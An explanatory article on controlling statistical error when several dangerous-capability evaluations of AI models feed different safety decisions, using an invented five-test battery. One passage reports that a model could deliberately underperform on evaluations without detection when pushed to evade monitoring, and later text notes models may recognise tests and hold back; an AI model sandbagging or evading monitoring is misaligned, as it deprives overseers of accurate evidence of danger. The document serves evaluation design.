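# Controlling statistical error across several dangerous-capability evaluations that feed different decisions

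## What the evaluations decide and how they can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, under conditions meant to bring out its full ability. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A model normally undergoes a battery of several evaluations, and different parts of the battery inform different decisions. A biology result may determine whether the developer filters dangerous requests, and an AI research result may determine how heavily it guards the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

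Each of these results depends partly on chance, because a model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, and an evaluation samples a limited number of attempts. The risk of a wrong answer may be acceptably small for a single test, but at least one wrong answer becomes likely when a developer runs a battery of tests at several stages and repeats it for each new version. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem and have developed remedies for it in other fields, such as drug trials. Applying them here requires some care because the errors affect separate decisions and do very different amounts of harm.

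### From a result to a measure

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its members' practices, describes three common designs. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe enough. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, that experts believe could get an attacker past a barrier to causing serious harm. In a threat simulation, novices work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Developers can reserve the more demanding designs for models that the simpler ones fail to clear, though in practice they often run several designs at once.

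What happens next depends on the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties capabilities to protective measures. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say that under such a policy, if a measurable indicator of risk reaches its threshold, a matching control should have to reach its own threshold, and the developer should pause if it cannot. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and risk thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

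For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, sets a biology threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The linked measures are mainly safeguards against misuse: classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and a continuing search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards).

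The clearest recent case in cyber is OpenAI's model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level if it can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical finding also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The framework's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.

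Anthropic considers its AI research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with even greater acceleration likely to follow. Much of the response concerns security. Anthropic plans ambitious projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers, and it plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats. It also recommends that the whole industry protect model weights well enough to hold off top-tier states, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

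None of these thresholds is a test score. Anthropic writes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. The designer of an evaluation therefore has to choose a score to represent the capability. This is usually a threshold rate, the success rate at or above which the capability counts as present for the decision at hand. Choosing it requires expert judgement that statistics cannot replace. The designer can then use statistics to work out how reliably a finite number of attempts shows whether a model's success rate reaches the threshold rate.

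That reliability matters most when a result is close to the threshold, as some real results have been. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as its second author, reports that in August 2026 Anthropic put the overall acceleration of its progress, whatever the cause, at less than a factor of 2, while the outside evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from the company's unredacted figures. According to the same article, Anthropic declared in November that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Such a forecast doesn't have an error rate the way a test does. Anthropic had already written in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Formal error control applies only to the part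 of such a decision that is based on scored attempts.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator clears a model by concluding that a capability lies below its threshold rate, so the developer does not apply the linked measure. A false clearance occurs when the cleared model does have the capability, and people may then use a dangerous model without the protection the framework called for. A false alarm occurs when the evaluator flags, or fails to clear, a model that lacks the capability.

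Failing to clear a model is a weaker finding than showing that it is dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It did not conclude that the model had the capability until 1 September, after further evaluations. If those evaluations had shown that Astra lacked the capability, the August finding would have been a false alarm that delayed the model's development and release. OpenAI also warned that its extra checks could slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security. The harms of a false alarm differ greatly in size from those of a false clearance, so a designer sets the two error rates separately.

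Some errors are not due to chance. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model may have seen the test material in training (contamination), so it built a new set of 20 more recent flaws. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which tends to cause false alarms. Underperformance makes a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators can miss a real danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. Running more attempts would not fix either problem. The error rates below assume that the attempts reflect what the model can really do.

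### An invented battery of five evaluations

The worked examples from here on use an invented battery of five evaluations, with invented numbers. In each evaluation, the model makes 100 attempts, and the evaluator scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The threshold rate is 10% for all five. A harmless model succeeds 2% of the time, because a model without the capability will occasionally succeed by luck or because the grader is lenient.

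| Evaluations | Field | Measure they decide | The developer skips the measure only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Biology | Misuse safeguards | both A1 and A2 clear the model |
| B1, B2 | Cyber | Restricted access | both B1 and B2 clear the model |
| C1 | AI research | Security of the model weights | C1 clears the model |

Real evaluation batteries are less uniform than this example, but equal sizes and rates keep the arithmetic short and make it easier to see which differences come from the method.

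### The statistical terms, on one evaluation

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. For A1 alone, the null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at least 10%, meaning that the capability is present. Rejecting this hypothesis clears the model, and doing so wrongly is a false clearance. A designer could also start from the opposite claim, with quite different results, but OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" matches the approach used here, which presumes the danger is present until the evidence rules it out.

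Suppose the model succeeds 4 times in 100. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the null hypothesis if the null hypothesis were true. The evaluator calculates it for a true success rate of exactly 10%, the rate under the null hypothesis that is easiest to mistake for a harmless one. A model with that rate would succeed 4 or fewer times in 2.4% of such tests, so the p-value is 0.024. With 5 successes it would be 0.058. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the model is dangerous, so 0.024 does not mean there is a 2.4% chance that it is. Calculating that chance would also require knowing how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test.

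The significance level is the largest p-value at which the evaluator will reject, and the designer fixes it before seeing any data. At a level of 5%, the evaluator clears the model if it succeeds 4 times or fewer. The level caps the probability of a false clearance. Because successes come only in whole numbers, the actual probability is 2.4% at the threshold rate and lower for a more capable model.

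Power is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. In A1, this is the probability of clearing a model that lacks the capability. For the harmless model with its 2% success rate, power is 94.9%, so the chance of a false alarm is 5.1%. A power figure means little without the success rate it assumes. A model with a true rate of 8% is also below the threshold, but A1 would clear it only 9% of the time.

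An e-value measures the same evidence in another way, and the easiest way to understand it is as the outcome of a bet. A sceptic who doubts the null hypothesis starts with $1 and stakes all the money in hand on each attempt in turn. Every failure by the model multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, about 1.089, and every success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. These multipliers compare how probable each outcome is for the harmless model and for a model at the threshold. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

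0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1,

and at any higher rate it is below 1. The sceptic therefore cannot expect to profit if the null hypothesis is true. The money in hand is the e-value: a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so that a large value counts against it.

When the null hypothesis is true, the chance of turning $1 into $20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who wants a 5% level can therefore clear the model once the e-value reaches 20. After 100 attempts, the sceptic holds about $168 if there were 2 successes, about $31 if there were 3, and $5.70 if there were 4. So 4 successes clear the model by the p-value but not by this e-value. For an evaluator who looks only at the end, using the e-value lowers power against the harmless model from 94.9% to 85.9%. The advantage of the e-value is that the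 1-in-20 limit holds even if the evaluator checks the money after every attempt and stops on reaching $20. The ordinary p-value loses its guarantee if the evaluator checks it repeatedly and stops early.

### How the errors add up

Suppose a model has every capability tested, so that all five null hypotheses are true. If the results are independent and each test has the full 5% chance of a wrong rejection, the chance that all five avoid the error is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 0.774. The chance of at least one false clearance is therefore 22.6%. In the invented battery, the whole-number cut-off keeps the chance at 2.4% per test and 11.3% in total, but a designer who promises only 5% per test can guarantee no total below 22.6%.

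Repeating the evaluations raises the chance of at least one wrong rejection further. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has required a safety review since the summer of 2026 before a model moves to the next of three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment). A developer that ran five evaluations with fresh attempts at each of three stages would run fifteen tests. At 5% each, the chance of at least one wrong rejection would be 53.7%.

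False alarms also accumulate, so there is a 23.0% chance that at least one of the five evaluations fails to clear a harmless model. Because the developer skips the misuse safeguards only if both biology evaluations clear the model, a harmless model gets those safeguards 9.9% of the time, nearly double the rate for a single test. The same rule means that the developer still applies the safeguards if A1 falsely clears a model but A2 does not. Any correction that makes each test harder to pass lowers the chance of false clearance but, with the number of attempts unchanged, raises the chance of false alarm.

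The designer therefore starts with the claim that each test must establish and the number of attempts that requires, then decides how much error each decision can tolerate. These need to be settled before the designer chooses which errors to count together and which correction to apply to them, adjusts for results that are not independent, and sets rules for stopping early and retesting. All of these choices belong in a written plan before the first attempt.

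## Stating what each test must show, and how many trials that takes

Before the first attempt, an evaluator has to decide which claim the attempts must prove. The evaluator can assume the capability is absent unless the attempts show it, or assume it is present unless they rule it out, as the worked test of A1 did. A significance level limits only one kind of error, so this choice determines whether it limits the chance of wrongly finding the capability or of wrongly ruling it out.

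### Which error the significance level limits

Suppose the evaluator of A1 assumes the capability is absent unless the test shows otherwise. The null hypothesis is then that the model's true success rate is below 10%, and rejecting it flags the model. Testing at the 5% level limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of a false clearance. With 100 attempts, the evaluator needs at least 16 successes to reject. A model with a true rate of 15%, well over the threshold, falls short of 16 in 57% of tests. If the developer treats "not shown" as "absent", it will leave the safeguards off that model more often than not.

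Under "present unless ruled out", the 5% level caps the rate of false clearances instead, and the evaluator still clears the model at 4 successes or fewer. The level no longer caps false alarms, so the designer has to limit them by running enough attempts.

A result of 5 to 15 successes proves neither claim. In that wide middle range, the developer does nothing under the "absent unless shown" framing but applies the full measure under "present unless ruled out".

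The framing also determines whether a developer who wants to avoid the measure benefits from a small test. With only 20 attempts and "absent unless shown", the evaluator needs 5 successes to flag a model, and a model with a true rate of 20%, twice the threshold, goes unflagged 63% of the time. With the same 20 attempts and "present unless ruled out", the evaluator cannot clear even a model that fails every attempt, because a model exactly at the threshold would do so 12.2% of the time. A clearance therefore needs the "present unless ruled out" framing, in which weak evidence counts against clearing. Similarly, when an assessment compares a new model with an older one already judged safe, the evaluator has to show that any difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, because it is easy to find no significant difference with few attempts.

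*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) traces the problem to the fact that alignment research must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do, whereas mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put this in statistical form by asking when an evaluator who observes k successes in n independent trials can rigorously conclude that the true rate is below a safety threshold p0. They write that current practice readily produces evidence that a capability is present but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it is absent.

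The test is older than its use in capability evaluations. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of ways to verify software from sampled runs, describes testing the hypothesis that a probability is at least p0 against the hypothesis that it is at most a lower rate p1. The designer of a capability evaluation also has to name two rates, which in the invented battery are the 10% threshold rate and the 2% rate of a harmless model. The designer guarantees nothing about false alarms for a model whose rate falls between the two.

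The claim must also specify what counts as one attempt, because an attacker may make many. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) takes a published evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four successive steps. It calculates how many attempts a model could make in real use while the chance of finishing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 attempts at single steps if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps the progress it has made. Both figures assume that success rates in real use never exceed those measured from the prepared starting points, which the evaluation does not test. A designer who expects persistent attackers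 should set a lower threshold success rate per attempt.

### The exact test

Let a model with true success rate p make n independent attempts (trials, in the statistical literature). The binomial distribution gives the probability of c successes or fewer:

P(c or fewer) = the sum, for x from 0 to c, of C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts succeed. This probability falls as p rises, so the designer only needs to check it at the threshold p0. The designer then chooses the largest c that keeps the probability at p0 no higher than the significance level α. Clearing only models that succeed c times or fewer keeps the false-clearance rate at or below α for every model that has the capability. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly rather than an approximation.

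The arithmetic is simplest when the designer allows no successes at all. The condition becomes

(1 − p0)^n ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0).

For a 10% threshold rate and α = 5%, 29 attempts are enough, since 0.9^29 is 4.7%, but 28 are slightly too few, since 0.9^28 is 5.2%. A 1% threshold rate takes 299 attempts and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, so dividing the rate by ten multiplies the attempts by about ten.

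By the same condition, an evaluator who sees n failures and no successes can reject, at the 5% level, every true success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. One hundred failures with no successes therefore rule out rates above about 3% (2.95% by the full formula). At the 1% level, the 3 becomes 4.6.

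A design that allows no successes needs the fewest attempts, but it often fails to clear harmless models. A model with a 2% success rate would succeed at least once in 29 attempts 44% of the time, and the evaluator would then fail to clear it. Allowing a few successes in a longer test reduces these false alarms. The table gives the shortest test for each cut-off at a 10% threshold rate and a 5% level, with the battery's own design in the last row.

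| Most successes allowed | Attempts | False clearance at a true rate of 10% | Chance of clearing a 2% model | Chance of clearing a 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 55.7% | 22.6% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 76.5% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 87.7% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 76 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 89 | 5.0% | 96.7% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 100 | 2.4% | 94.9% | 43.6% |

The last two rows share a cut-off. The eleven extra attempts halve the rate of false clearances and cost a little power, which may be a good trade, though a designer should make it on purpose. (One hundred is a round number, and that is why the battery uses it.)

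The right-hand column matters if real harmless models score higher than the designer guessed. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts lacks the capability by the battery's definition, but A1 clears it only 44% of the time. Clearing it about 80% of the time would take about 180 attempts and a cut-off of 11 successes. Clearing a model at 8% equally often would take about 1,300 attempts. The number of attempts grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the model's rate and the threshold, so the designer needs to estimate how often harmless models succeed before setting the test's length.

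### Negative results that were too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered. These evaluations ran too few attempts to have a good chance of proving absence at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. The verdict depends on the threshold one reads into each policy, and Stelling and colleagues found that company frameworks often give no measurable one. But some evaluations fall short at any plausible threshold. The Gemini evaluation recorded ten failures in ten attempts at each step, which rules out only true success rates above 26%. No result from ten attempts could clear a model at a 10% threshold.

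Evaluations of models' behavior, rather than their capabilities, have the same weakness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that evaluators often draw a single output per prompt, and that even the hundreds drawn in more careful work are probably too few to understand a model's propensity to misbehave. Three hundred clean outputs rule out a rate above 1%. A model with a rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean outputs 22% of the time, but would misbehave about 5,000 times in a million such requests.

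Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which lets the evaluator stop once there is enough evidence. They say it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

### Why the usual error bars fail here

Many evaluation reports give the observed success rate, p̂, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of trials. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised test sets, which often hold tens to hundreds of questions, are too small for this approximation.

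The failure is easy to see at success rates near zero, where clearance is decided. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the evaluator were certain that the model never succeeds. With 2 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true success rate. They drew true rates evenly from between 0 and 1 and generated test results for sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all true rates, and coverage is far worse for rare events. *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026), a statistics paper, reports a simulation in which 1,000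 trials would produce half an event on average. The upper limit from the normal approximation covered the true rate only 39.5% of the time. The limit from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the observed data, did no better, because resampling data with no events can only produce more data with no events.

Using the normal approximation would change the decision for A1. An evaluator who clears the model whenever the approximation's one-sided 95% upper limit is below 10% would clear it at 6 successes. A model exactly at the 10% threshold gets 6 or fewer successes 11.7% of the time, so the real false-clearance rate would be more than double the stated 5%.

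Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation that stays between 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every true rate as equally likely before the test. They consider the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval wider than necessary. Their advice is sound for error bars on a leaderboard, but a clearance needs a guarantee at the threshold rate, which good average coverage does not supply. The one-sided Wilson limit would clear A1's model at 5 successes, with a false-clearance rate of 5.8%. The uniform-prior calculation happens to agree with the exact test here. After 5 successes, it gives a 5.4% probability that the true rate is 10% or more, which is slightly too high to clear the model.

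The exact interval and the exact test lead to the same decision. With 4 successes in 100 trials, the interval's one-sided 95% upper limit is 8.9%, and with 5 it is 10.2%, so requiring a limit below 10% clears a model with at most 4 successes, just as the test does. Publishing the limit along with the verdict requires no extra trials and lets readers apply a different threshold.

### How rare a capability a test can rule out

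The required number of attempts grows as the threshold rate falls, so below some rate, running enough attempts becomes impractical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out that rate for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harm at an elevated rate p and that it does so at an acceptable lower rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n clean outputs, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the elevated rate by

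Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

A factor near 1 means the clean record changes almost nothing, and a factor near 0 means it is strongly reassuring. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can change belief under a fixed testing budget. For reassurance, the best result is a clean record on every attempt the budget allows. In A1, with p = 10%, rp = 2% and 100 attempts, the factor is about 1/5,000. This is the reciprocal of the e-value from the betting example, so the sceptic who bets against the capability would hold about $5,000 after 100 straight failures.

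When p is small, ln Λ is approximately −np(1 − r). To shrink the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the evaluator therefore needs about −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] attempts. If the budget stops at N attempts, solving for p gives the lowest rate at which a clean record can still do the job:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 attempts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, a perfect record cuts the odds that the model is at the elevated rate by less than half. Kaur argues that if a biological, chemical or nuclear category is that rare, the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any of these categories is that rare, since nobody has good measurements of the rates.

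The boundary depends slightly on the standard chosen. If the evaluator instead wants a false-clearance rate of 5% with no successes allowed, the rule of three gives a boundary of 3 in 100,000 for the same 100,000 attempts. The number of attempts matters far more. An evaluator may be able to run 100,000 attempts when each is a short prompt and a short answer, but may manage only 300 when each is a cyber operation that occupies an AI agent for hours. With 300 attempts, the boundary is 1%.

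Kaur also checked eight public test suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts, against these requirements. Seven of the eight exceed the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification under 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests 59.4% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1% of the time.

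Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. In Kaur's audit, the suites had between a 14.9% and a 59.3% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. The audit assumes the harm rates and takes only the number of prompts from each suite. One suite measures whether models refuse safe requests, another is a multiple-choice quiz, and most of the others test whether a model complies with harmful requests rather than whether it could carry them out. The same arithmetic still applies to capability evaluations.

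A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so observing only one favours the safer hypothesis, as Kaur's formula confirms. Kaur calculates that observing none carries 1.4 times the evidence of observing one, and presents this as a case of absence outweighing a failure, but both results support the safer hypothesis and differ only in how strongly. A1's cut-off reflects the same logic, since 3 or 4 successes in 100 are fewer than a capable model would usually achieve.

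A designer can also move the boundary by making each attempt more informative. Kaur illustrates this with an expert campaign that would draw harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that draws no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. The whole campaign counts as one attempt, however many prompts the expert tries, because each prompt depends on the last. In the invented battery, if better tools raised a capable model's success rate from 10% to 30%, and the designer could justify raising the threshold rate to match, the test would need only nine attempts without a success instead of 29.

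### What no sample size repairs

All these calculations concern the success rate that a particular set-up gets from a model on a given set of tasks. When the set-up is weak, more attempts give a more precise estimate of a rate that understates what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

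If an evaluator had run B1 with the weaker scaffolding, where the true success rate is 5%, the test would have cleared the model 44% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, it would have done so almost every time. The statistics would have been correct for the model with that scaffolding, but would have badly understated what the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when a model is doing its best. Without exceptions, this would mean that no clearance is ever justified, but they allow one in principle for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the capability, and they may have advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations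 meet even this condition, and they think the case is worse for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

An evaluator can check part of this with what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the set-up draws the capability out of the reference model 90% of the time, poor tools are a less likely explanation for failure in the model under test. The check does not work if the model under test recognises the test and holds back. Outsiders usually cannot judge even whether poor tools explain a failure. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post on the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies underestimate their models’ capabilities because their elicitation is weak, and they share too little for anyone else to tell by how much.

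Gaps in test coverage also lead to underestimates of how dangerous a model is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models an evaluator whose tests have only a 10% chance of detecting dangers beyond a certain severity. Past that severity, the estimate falls further and further below the true level of danger.

The tasks may also be the wrong ones. If a model fails every task in one set, that puts no upper limit on its success rate on another set unless the evaluator has some reason to link the two. Kaur compared two public suites with 9,089 real user queries and found the suites' prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the suites resemble a real attack, which is what matters for severe harm.

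*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the task to measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than with conventional tools alone. This measure is closer to what the biology thresholds describe, but each attempt requires its own human participant, so the designer may have to accept a higher threshold rate or a larger error.

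Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a finite number of tests from outside a system cannot, in general, certify that a property holds for every input, even when the system belongs to a simple class such as logic circuits of limited size. They also show that average performance across several environments can sometimes be certified, and they calculate how many tests that takes. A designer should therefore state the claim as a rate over a named pool of tasks with named tools. For example, one hundred attempts can support the claim that a model succeeds on fewer than 10% of attempts at tasks drawn from the A1 pool with the tools provided, but not the claim that it could never help anyone make a weapon.

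## Setting the error rate from the cost of each decision

The worked tests so far have used a 5% level, but nothing about the decisions justifies that figure. If C1 wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer pays for security it did not need and may release a feature some weeks late. If C1 wrongly clears a model that can automate AI research, the developer may leave it where a hostile state can steal it. A designer who uses 5% both for this test and for one whose worst outcome is a nuisance treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

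Drug trials also use customary error rates, which came from other industries, particularly manufacturing (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*). The loss from rejecting a good product on a factory line has little to do with the loss from rejecting a drug that works.

### The rule for clearing a model

Let q be the probability, once the results are in, that the model has the capability. Statisticians call this the posterior probability. Let C_clearance be the cost of a false clearance and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of q × C_clearance, and applying the measure has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_alarm. Clearing is the cheaper choice when

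q < C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_clearance).

If a false clearance is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should clear the model only when q is below 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, q has to be below 0.1%.

To calculate q, the evaluator needs a prior, the probability that the model has the capability before anyone tests it. Odds make the calculation easy. The prior odds O0 are the prior probability divided by one minus itself, and the result of the test multiplies them by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is the probability of that result for a model at the threshold rate divided by its probability for a harmless model. Writing L for C_clearance / C_alarm, the rule becomes

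Λ < 1 / (L × O0).

Kaur derives the same bound and uses it to set τ, the factor by which a clean record must shrink the odds that the model is unsafe. The loss ratio is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. A regulator who sets this ratio at 100 and starts from even odds needs τ = 0.01. The regulator then needs 915 prompts without a harmful output to tell a harm rate of 1% from one half as large, about three times as many as a 5% false-certification rate requires. The same comparison takes 9,204 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur considers 915 prompts well within reach of existing practice and 92,097 out of reach.

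These numbers depend much more on how rare the harm is than on the loss ratio, because multiplying the loss ratio by ten adds only a fixed number of prompts.

### The rule applied to C1

C1 is the easiest case in the invented battery because a single test settles the decision. When two tests feed one decision, the costs apply to the decision as a whole, and the correction procedure splits its total error budget between the tests. Suppose the developer gives the model a 20% chance of having the capability, which makes the prior odds 0.25.

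At a cost ratio of 1:50, Λ must fall to 1/(50 × 0.25) = 0.08. Each failed attempt multiplies Λ by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918, so the model must fail 30 times without a success. At 1:1000, Λ must fall to 0.004, which takes 65 failures. A single success multiplies Λ by 5, which takes another 19 failures to offset.

Tests of 30 and 65 attempts are the shortest that could justify a clearance, but neither is a good design. A harmless model has no successes in 30 attempts 55% of the time, and in 65 attempts only 27% of the time. The designer has to weigh those false alarms too.

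### Choosing α by expected cost

Let π be the prior probability of the capability, α the probability of clearing a model at the threshold rate, and β the probability of failing to clear a harmless one. Measured in units of one false alarm, the expected cost of a test is

π × α × L + (1 − π) × β.

The cut-off determines both α and β, so the best cut-off is the one with the lowest total. For C1, with 100 attempts and a 20% prior, the totals are as follows.

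| Most successes allowed | False clearance (α) | False alarm (β) | Expected cost at 1:50 | Expected cost at 1:1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never clear | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 86.7% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 59.7% | 0.48 | **0.54** |
| 2 | 0.19% | 32.3% | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.78% | 14.1% | **0.19** | 1.68 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 0.28 | 4.78 |

The usual cut-off of 4 successes is slightly too lenient at a cost ratio of 1:50. It is far too lenient at 1:1000, where its expected cost is six times that of running no test and always applying the measure. The best α at 1:1000 is 0.03%, but the developer then guards the weights of a harmless model 60% of the time.

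The best α also depends on the length of the test. At a ratio of 1:50, it is 4.2% with 30 attempts, 0.78% with 100 and 0.14% with 200, because a longer test can lower both error rates at once, and lowering both is better than using all the improvement on one. A framework that fixed one α for a decision, regardless of the number of attempts, would therefore set the wrong α for most tests.

The designer can use the same sum to decide whether to run more attempts. With 200 attempts at 1:1000, the best cut-off is 6 successes. A harmless model then triggers a false alarm 10.9% of the time, and the expected cost drops from 0.54 to 0.12. The second hundred attempts are worth running if they cost less than about 0.42 of a false alarm.

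These calculations assume that the model succeeds either 2% or 10% of the time. A model that succeeds 30% of the time is much less likely to be wrongly cleared, but would probably do more harm if it were. A model at 5% counts as harmless but would usually fail these stricter cut-offs. A designer with data on earlier models can replace the two rates with a distribution of rates and minimise the same sum.

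### What belongs in the two costs

C_clearance should be the harm expected from not having the measure in place, rather than the full harm of the catastrophe. It therefore also depends on how likely anyone is to exploit the model and how much of the harm the measure would have prevented. If tighter security would stop only half the likely thefts, C_clearance is half the harm expected from those thefts.

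Safeguards that stay in place after a clearance further reduce the expected harm from a wrong clearance. If they stop nine attacks in ten, the 1:1000 ratio becomes 1:100, and the best cut-off for C1 rises from 1 success to 3. This adjustment holds only if the safeguards are that effective, and an attacker skilled enough to defeat the missing measure may well defeat them too.

Reversibility matters for the same reason. A developer that wrongly clears a model for restricted cyber work can limit access once misuse appears, so most of the harm occurs before then. But it cannot recall stolen or published weights. This is a reason to set a higher cost ratio for C1 than for B1 and B2, even if a single misuse of each capability would do equal damage.

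If a follow-up test can clear a false alarm in a tenth of the time that the measure would otherwise last, the false alarm does about a tenth as much harm. The ratio then goes from 1:50 to 1:500, and the best cut-off falls from 3 successes to 2. A quick retest is therefore a reason to set a stricter cut-off the first time. OpenAI's caution over Astra while it ran further evaluations fits this reasoning. This holds only if the retest is reliable and the developer does not repeat it until the model passes.

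### The precedent in drug approval

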